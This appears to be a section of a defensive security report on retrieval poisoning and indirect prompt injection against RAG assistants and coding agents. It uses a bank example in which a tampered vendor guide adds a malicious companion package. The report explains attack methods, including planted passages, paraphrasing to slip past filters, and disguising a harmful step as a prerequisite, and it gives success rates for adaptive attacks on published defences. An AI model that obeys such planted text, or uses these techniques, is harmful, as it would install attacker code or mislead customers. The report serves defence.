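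Suppose the bank's assistant retrieves ten passages and treats each as its own group. Six of the answers give "ten business days", one gives "sixty", and three give no period. The final answer is ten business days. Even if the attacker repeats "sixty" a hundred times in the planted passage, it counts only once.

This lets Xiang and colleagues prove, for some questions, that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows everything about the system, provided that no more than a set number of passages are malicious. Their tests mostly allowed one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a proven guarantee for 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly, with no guarantees. The method can't prove that the other 33% of questions RobustRAG answered correctly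 are safe, though they may still be hard to attack.

The guarantee needs more useful honest passages than malicious ones. If n retrieved passages originally give the right answer and the attacker can replace k′ of them, a simple majority count requires

$$n - k' > k'$$

With n = 6 and k′ = 1, the right answer wins by five to one, but with n = 2 the count is tied at one to one and the guarantee fails. This limit matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues found only one correct text in the top five for most Natural Questions queries. In their attack tests, planted texts usually filled most of the five places, far more than RobustRAG's guarantee covers, which helps to explain the success rates of around 30%. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) checks documents at ingestion, retrieval and generation, but it has the same limit because its last two checks recover the right answer only while planted texts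 are a minority of those retrieved.

The guarantee is even weaker when a vendor is the only source on its own product. The six passages containing "ten business days" may come from six pages, but all six are in the same manual. Someone who takes over the vendor's account can change them all, which makes k′ 6 and leaves no unaltered passage. The proof still holds for one malicious passage, but it does not cover this attack.

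Counting one vote per publisher would be more accurate, but it would leave only one vote. The bank would do better to add a source that the vendor's website can't change, such as the bank's signed contract with the vendor, and have the assistant flag any disagreement. This works only for terms the contract covers.

### Three filters in a row

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters, on the assumption that a planted document will rarely pass all of them. The clustering filter compares the retrieved documents using a second embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The wording filter drops any document whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question. The consistency filter has a language model answer the question from memory and drops documents that strongly contradict that answer, unless they contain evidence of a legitimate update.

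With 50 documents retrieved per question and the first two filters running, the results against *PoisonedRAG*'s black-box attack were as follows.

| Benchmark | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy after | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 76% | 82% |

The wording filter accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. On its own, it cut attack success on Natural Questions to 4%, because this attack begins each document with the question. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead, the system retrieved the planted documents almost as often, and the filter caught almost none of them. Attack success with the first two filters was then 32% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA. Adding the consistency filter lowered the Natural Questions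 figure to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

Bin Munir and colleagues first found that RobustRAG, an earlier defence, answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly. With a better setting, it reached 67% accuracy and 3.3% attack success on 30 questions, both better than TRIS. They also withdrew any claim that TRIS resists adaptive attackers better than TrustRAG with its optional language-model check.

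In Bin Munir and colleagues' tests, clustering became unreliable when the system retrieved only five documents, and attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. The consistency filter also depends on what the model already knows. The filter kept every document on ten questions about events after the model's training, so it would not protect the bank from poisoned documents about an error code that the vendor introduced this morning. The exception for legitimate updates may also let through Lu and colleagues' planted documents, which give an invented reason why the old answer changed. Bin Munir and colleagues have not yet tested their defence against an attacker who knows which second embedding model they use, or one who knows the whole system.

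### Tracing and removing a poisoned document

Once someone reports a wrong answer, the operator has to find the document behind it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the words in the retrieved documents that push the model hardest towards giving an answer. They score each token by

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\|\nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n})\right\|_2$$

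where xᵢ is the token's embedding and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The score is high if a tiny change to the token would greatly change the probability of that phrase. Their program, TRACE, collects the highest-scoring words from each of five retrieved documents and keeps those that appear in at least three or four of them. It then repeats the test with each of those words in place of the phrase, and raises an alarm if the same influential words keep recurring.

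With balanced settings, TRACE detected about 88% of poisoned sets and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. With more sensitive settings, it detected over 90% of poisoned sets for nearly every model, and its output included part of the attacker's answer in roughly 90% of cases on two of the three benchmarks. False alarms are more common when genuine documents agree, and the rate rose to 39% in 17 sets where at least three of them supported the right answer. The vendor's manual, which gives its refund terms on six pages, would closely resemble those sets.

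TRACE would also miss a single altered page, because its settings require the same word to appear in several documents. And it needs access to the model's internals, so a bank couldn't run it on a commercial model it rents.

RAGForensics, an earlier tool, starts from a wrong answer that someone has already noticed and asks a language model which passages caused it. When Chen and colleagues ran it with three small models, it detected 85% to 99% of the attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question, compared with about 1 to 9 for TRACE. Every test used *PoisonedRAG*'s five planted documents. The bank can make tracing a wrong answer much easier by recording, with each answer, which chunks the model received and which version of the page they came from, because staff would then have five passages to read.

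Deleting the planted passages is only part of the repair. In the building-rules system, planted claims reached the model through the graph descriptions even when none of the planted passages did. The full model input captured for two such questions contained the false claim in the descriptions every time. Since the descriptions don't record their sources, an operator can't simply delete the affected ones. It is safer to rebuild the graph, and any summaries the system has made, from documents that someone has checked.

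The bank should first block the page, because if it deletes the chunk while the vendor's page is still wrong, a later crawl may bring it back. It should keep a copy of the bad version as evidence, since the vendor may have overwritten its own. Then it can clear saved answers, re-index, and ask the original question again in several wordings. If a coding agent read the page, staff also need to search the bank's own projects for whatever the agent wrote, including rules in files such as `CLAUDE.md`. The bank can't clear a documentation service's copy, so it has to ask the service to refresh it.

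## Tests of defences that limit what a retrieved document can cause

If the vendor's altered installation guide passes every filter, the coding agent's input will include the line `pip install examplepay examplepay-verify`. Any remaining defence then has to lower f, the chance that the model obeys the planted text, or e, the chance that obeying it causes harm. Some defences change how the model treats the text, while others restrict what the surrounding software will do on the model's behalf.

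### Marking retrieved text as data

The easiest defence to implement is to have the software put tags around each retrieved passage. The developer then uses the system prompt to tell the model to treat everything between the tags as reference material, not instructions. An attacker can write a closing tag into a document, so the software also has to remove or encode any tags in the passage.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes spotlighting, which marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Microsoft uses spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

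Marking takes little effort and probably stops many of the careless injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. But it relies on the model to act on the marks. It also gives the bank's programmer very little protection, because the marks show that the installation step came from the vendor's guide, which is where the programmer told the agent to look.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

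Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use OpenAI's order: system, developer, user, then tool. The last of these covers whatever a search or other tool returns, including web pages. They define the rule as

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

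Here Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses that higher-ranked sources allow, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the next source down. If any response is in both sets, the model follows all of these sources. Otherwise, it ignores the lower-ranked source.

When a web page contains an instruction to reveal a password and the system prompt forbids it, the model should ignore the page because the two conflict. The altered guide creates no such conflict, since the programmer wants a working payments library and the agent can install both that library and the companion package the guide adds. Read literally, this rule would lead a model that followed it perfectly to install the attacker's code.

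Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to respect higher-ranked instructions. An attacker model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break such an instruction, tested each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini then received a reward whenever a check by a short program showed that its answer had respected the instruction.

After training, the model resisted 88.2% of attempts by people who adapted their attacks, up from 63.8%. It also reached the top score on OpenAI's internal test of injections through tools, but that test uses fixed attacks. The model became slightly worse in ordinary use, and its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

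An operator that rents its model can impose a similar ranking when it assembles the input. Ahmed and colleagues combined such a ranking with a screen on user messages and a check on the model's answers. On 5,080 prepared samples, the combination cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which are all old now. The tests did not include attacks that use a model's internals to optimise the wording.

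### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Most of these results come from attacks written before the attacker had seen the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced. Their programs proposed a wording, ran it against the defended system, and repeatedly revised it based on how well it scored. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

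| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% |

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. They got past three of the four detectors that screen text for injections at that rate, and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time.

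One attack that beat prompt sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the harmful action as part of carrying out that request. Installation guides contain many genuine prerequisites, so an attacker who alters a guide needs to do little to disguise a harmful step.

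MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as caused by the retrieved text. Attackers with full knowledge of the method succeeded 95% of the time. The altered guide would probably pass even if it weren't designed to evade MELON, because an agent asked only to summarise the guide has no reason to install anything.

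These attackers had large computing budgets and could see whether each attempt worked. Someone who edits a vendor's manual gets no such feedback from the bank. But anyone can subscribe to the same commercial coding agent and test a poisoned guide on it. The only things they wouldn't know are the bank's own prompts and permissions.

Nasr and colleagues also criticise defences that train on a fixed list of attacks, and say the attacks have to evolve during training. Guo and colleagues' method trains on evolving attacks, which may be why it held up better against human attackers. Its failure rate of 11.8% would still be high for an agent that can run commands.

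### Results for current models

Developers now publish their own adaptive tests. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

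Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers tests by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, which it chose because they worked on several models. Its attack program, Shade, is closer to an adaptive attacker than the benchmark is. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. The probes in the table are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

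| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, one attempt | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | – |
| Benchmark, up to 15 attempts | Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | – |
| Shade, no probes | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Shade, with probes | Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Shade, no probes | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

The benchmark rows give the chance that an attacker succeeds within the stated number of attempts. Sonnet 5 is the less capable model but resisted attacks much better, so greater capability doesn't guarantee greater resistance. Shade's attacks may also transfer better to some models than to others.

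If each attempt against Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would break a scenario with probability

$$1-(1-0.0205)^{200} \approx 0.98$$

Shade broke only 45% of the scenarios, so some scenarios must fail repeatedly while others never do. Bagmar and Saraf found a similar pattern when they repeated their installation tests. A low average rate would do little to reassure the bank if its own set-up were one of the weak ones.

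Results on fixed benchmarks also become outdated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September card, the same model's rate is 4.8%, after the reported set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses its card. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, like the February results, depend heavily on the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for injections typed into the chat and higher rates for those that arrive through tools and outside content.

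A good score on these tests doesn't mean an agent handles documentation safely. Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% (lower is better) on an earlier version of the benchmark after 15 attempts. But in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, which included Opus 4.8, nearly every combination of model and harness followed an instruction in the project's documentation to install a package from an untrusted server.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the page

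CaMeL, a defence that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, builds on the programmer Simon Willison's suggestion that one model do the planning and another read the untrusted text. It doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how it works.

First, a planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the bank's programmer, a simplified version might be:

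```
guide = fetch(vendor_install_guide)
names = quarantined_model("Which packages does this guide require?", guide)
install(names)
```

An interpreter then runs the program and stores the guide as a value labelled as coming from outside. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the guide and returns the package names. The names inherit the guide's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and decides whether to allow the call.

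If the guide contains a hidden order to email the bank's passwords to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no email step and the guide can't add one. Clever wording doesn't change this, so adaptive attacks matter much less here than they do for marking or training. Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL, which several of them had helped to design.

The companion package is a harder case because the quarantined model correctly extracts both names the guide requires, `examplepay` and `examplepay-verify`, and the plan already includes an installation step. A policy that rejects every package name from an outside page would also block the real library. Accepting only names on an approved list would stop the attack, but the protection would then come from the list, which the bank could use without CaMeL.

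*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an option in FIDES, a related Microsoft design, that lets an untrusted value through if it can take only a few forms, such as yes or no. The bank could apply this by having the quarantined model choose from packages that the bank's staff have reviewed. A poisoned guide could then lead the model to choose the wrong package, but only from the reviewed ones.

Labels can also miss some kinds of influence. Suppose the program checks whether the guide requires a companion package and, if so, installs one whose name the planning model supplied. The guide determines whether the installation happens, but the name carries no outside label. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows in a formal model that labels that follow only data are not enough for some plans of this kind. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels such choices.

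Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger gap in CaMeL's protection when information passes between agents. They built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants and an orchestrator passed a summary to a second agent, which sent messages. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the second agent treated the summary as part of its user's request. An instruction hidden in the database therefore reached the second agent's planning model, and that agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Chang and colleagues' system of email and coding agents had the same weakness.

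On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. A revised version, which passes untrusted values between agents separately from instructions, cut the success rate to 0.0%. The revision also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly with the strongest models. These tests used CaMeL without any policies, so they measure the protection of the plan alone.

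The drawbacks of this design explain why most coding agents don't use it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL's default policy completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, and that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. Somebody also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool.

CaMeL does not protect against the altered refund page. The plan is to look up the refund period and tell the customer, and the quarantined model correctly extracts the sixty days stated on the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes more generally that separating the two models protects the sequence of actions but doesn't necessarily protect the data passing through it.

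### When the user asks the agent to follow the manual

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Taken strictly, this would prevent the agent from installing anything after reading the vendor's guide, even though that is what the programmer asked it to do.

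One possible defence is to let the agent follow ordinary steps but require independent confirmation for consequential ones. This depends partly on who decides which steps are consequential. If the model decides, an attacker can try to avoid the check by describing the extra package as routine. Park and colleagues' agents had tools for checking doubtful claims but didn't use them for the extra checks, so instructing the agent to verify things probably isn't enough. The software that runs the commands should require confirmation whenever a command adds a package, changes where packages come from or edits a file such as `CLAUDE.md`.

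The confirmation also has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. A PyPI listing or a second page of the vendor's manual isn't enough, because the attacker may control both. Asking the programmer may not help either, because they may know no more about the vendor's packages than the agent does. A more useful check is whether the account that publishes `examplepay` on PyPI also publishes `examplepay-verify`.

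In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C endorses the rule that when a model processes a party's text, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. The bank already runs the vendor's code in its payment app, so letting the vendor's guide cause the installation of another package from the vendor's own account gives the vendor little new power. The vendor would gain new power if its guide could introduce code from a stranger, so packages from other publishers, which many guides legitimately require, would need separate approval.

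With that kind of check, the reply works fairly well for packages but much less well for code. Suppose the altered guide contains an example that accepts payment notifications without checking their digital signatures. The agent copies it and the app appears to work, but an outsider can forge a notification. Copying an example looks like an ordinary step, so no confirmation rule would trigger. The bank would have to catch the error in code review or with a test that sends a forged notification.

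### Limits on packages, networks and permissions

The next table shows how some practical limits would affect two versions of the poisoned guide. One adds the attacker's companion package. The other keeps the genuine package name but makes `pip` also search the attacker's server. The entries are inferred from how the limits work, not taken from experiments.

| Limit | Attacker's companion package on PyPI | Genuine name, attacker's server |
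|---|---|---|
| No secrets within the agent's reach | The package runs but finds no keys to steal | Same |
| Network access only to listed sites | Doesn't stop the installation if PyPI is listed, but hinders sending data out | Stops it |
| Approved package registry only | Stops it unless a reviewer approved the package | Stops it if the agent can't add another source |
| Check on the package's age and owner | Stops a new package from a stranger | May miss it if the check reads only the PyPI record |
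| Human approval | Works if the person investigates the name | Works if the person reads the whole command |

Keeping secrets away from the agent protects the programmer's machine but not the bank's own servers, which need real payment keys. If the agent writes the fake package into the project, as the weakest model always did in Shmueli's tests, those servers might install it later. The bank therefore has to apply its package rules when it builds and deploys software as well as when the agent works.

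An agent limited to a list of network services can still leak data through the services on that list. Tallam and Miller note that a sandbox that permits email can't stop an injected instruction from making the agent send private data in a plausible message. Package registries carry a similar risk if the agent can upload to them, as a model did in the test that Sophos described. The bank's agents need to download packages but not to publish them.

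An approved registry would have been the strongest single limit on either guide. The agent's request for `examplepay-verify` would fail, and someone at the bank would then decide whether to add the package. That person could contact the vendor by a route that doesn't depend on the altered guide. But the delay tempts programmers to try to bypass the registry. Refused requests are also useful evidence, especially if several agents request the same unknown package soon after a guide has changed.

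Age checks take less work but are easier to defeat. A rule against installing packages less than 30 days old would have stopped the first installations in Hertz's experiment, which came within an hour. But an attacker could register the name, wait a month and then edit the guide. The rule would also delay genuine security updates unless the bank made exceptions for publishers it trusts.

Tallam and Miller warn that people who see too many approval requests approve them without reading. They suggest letting the software do harmless reading without approval, asking for light confirmation of changes within the user's own environment, and requiring strong approval for irreversible actions. Installing a package looks like a local change, but it can run a stranger's code immediately, so it belongs with the actions that need strong approval.

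Claude Code now relies less on people for this. Anthropic says the tool's default mode combines the injection probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, and argues that an attack has to defeat both. The second layer may add less protection than this implies, because Nasr and colleagues' attacks also got past combinations of guardrails.

None of these limits would stop a person from reading and believing a false refund period. Tallam and Miller propose scanning an agent's answers for suspicious links, disguised commands and contradictions with the task. "Refunds take sixty days" contains none of these, so the bank can catch the error only by checking the answer against a source the attacker hasn't changed, such as the bank's contract with the vendor.

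### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, doubts that anyone can eliminate prompt injection in current language models. Developers solved SQL injection, an older attack, by having databases keep user input separate from commands. He argues that a language model can't do the same, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Marking, training and detection add a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying technology lacks.

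He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a stranger can trick into misusing its owner's permissions. He therefore recommends fixed limits in ordinary software, and adds that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent. It compares prompt injection to scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The agent reads text from almost unlimited sources, and attackers change their methods when old ones stop working. OpenAI trained a model to search for new attacks. In one of these, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains its agent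 against the attacks it finds, and expects this to make attacks rarer and more expensive.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the problem needs continuing work because more automated agents and new kinds of content keep creating new openings. Google combines training with fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action and restricting which tools an agent may use in sequence. It can change those rules faster than it can retrain a model.

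The most encouraging evidence comes from browser tests of Opus 5, in which The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. According to Anthropic's September card, its browser attacks were developed against Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. If the Opus 5 test worked the same way, its result measures resistance to attacks designed for an older model. PYMNTS reports that even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker represents "meaningful risk".

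David C explains why a model can't offer a guarantee, but the argument doesn't set a minimum failure rate, and training may eventually make failures very rare. The argument also applies to the model, not the whole system. CaMeL enforces the separation in ordinary software, and it can stop outside text from adding an action when the planner can fix the task's steps in advance.

Even a model that never obeyed an unauthorised instruction would still repeat the false refund period and install the companion package.
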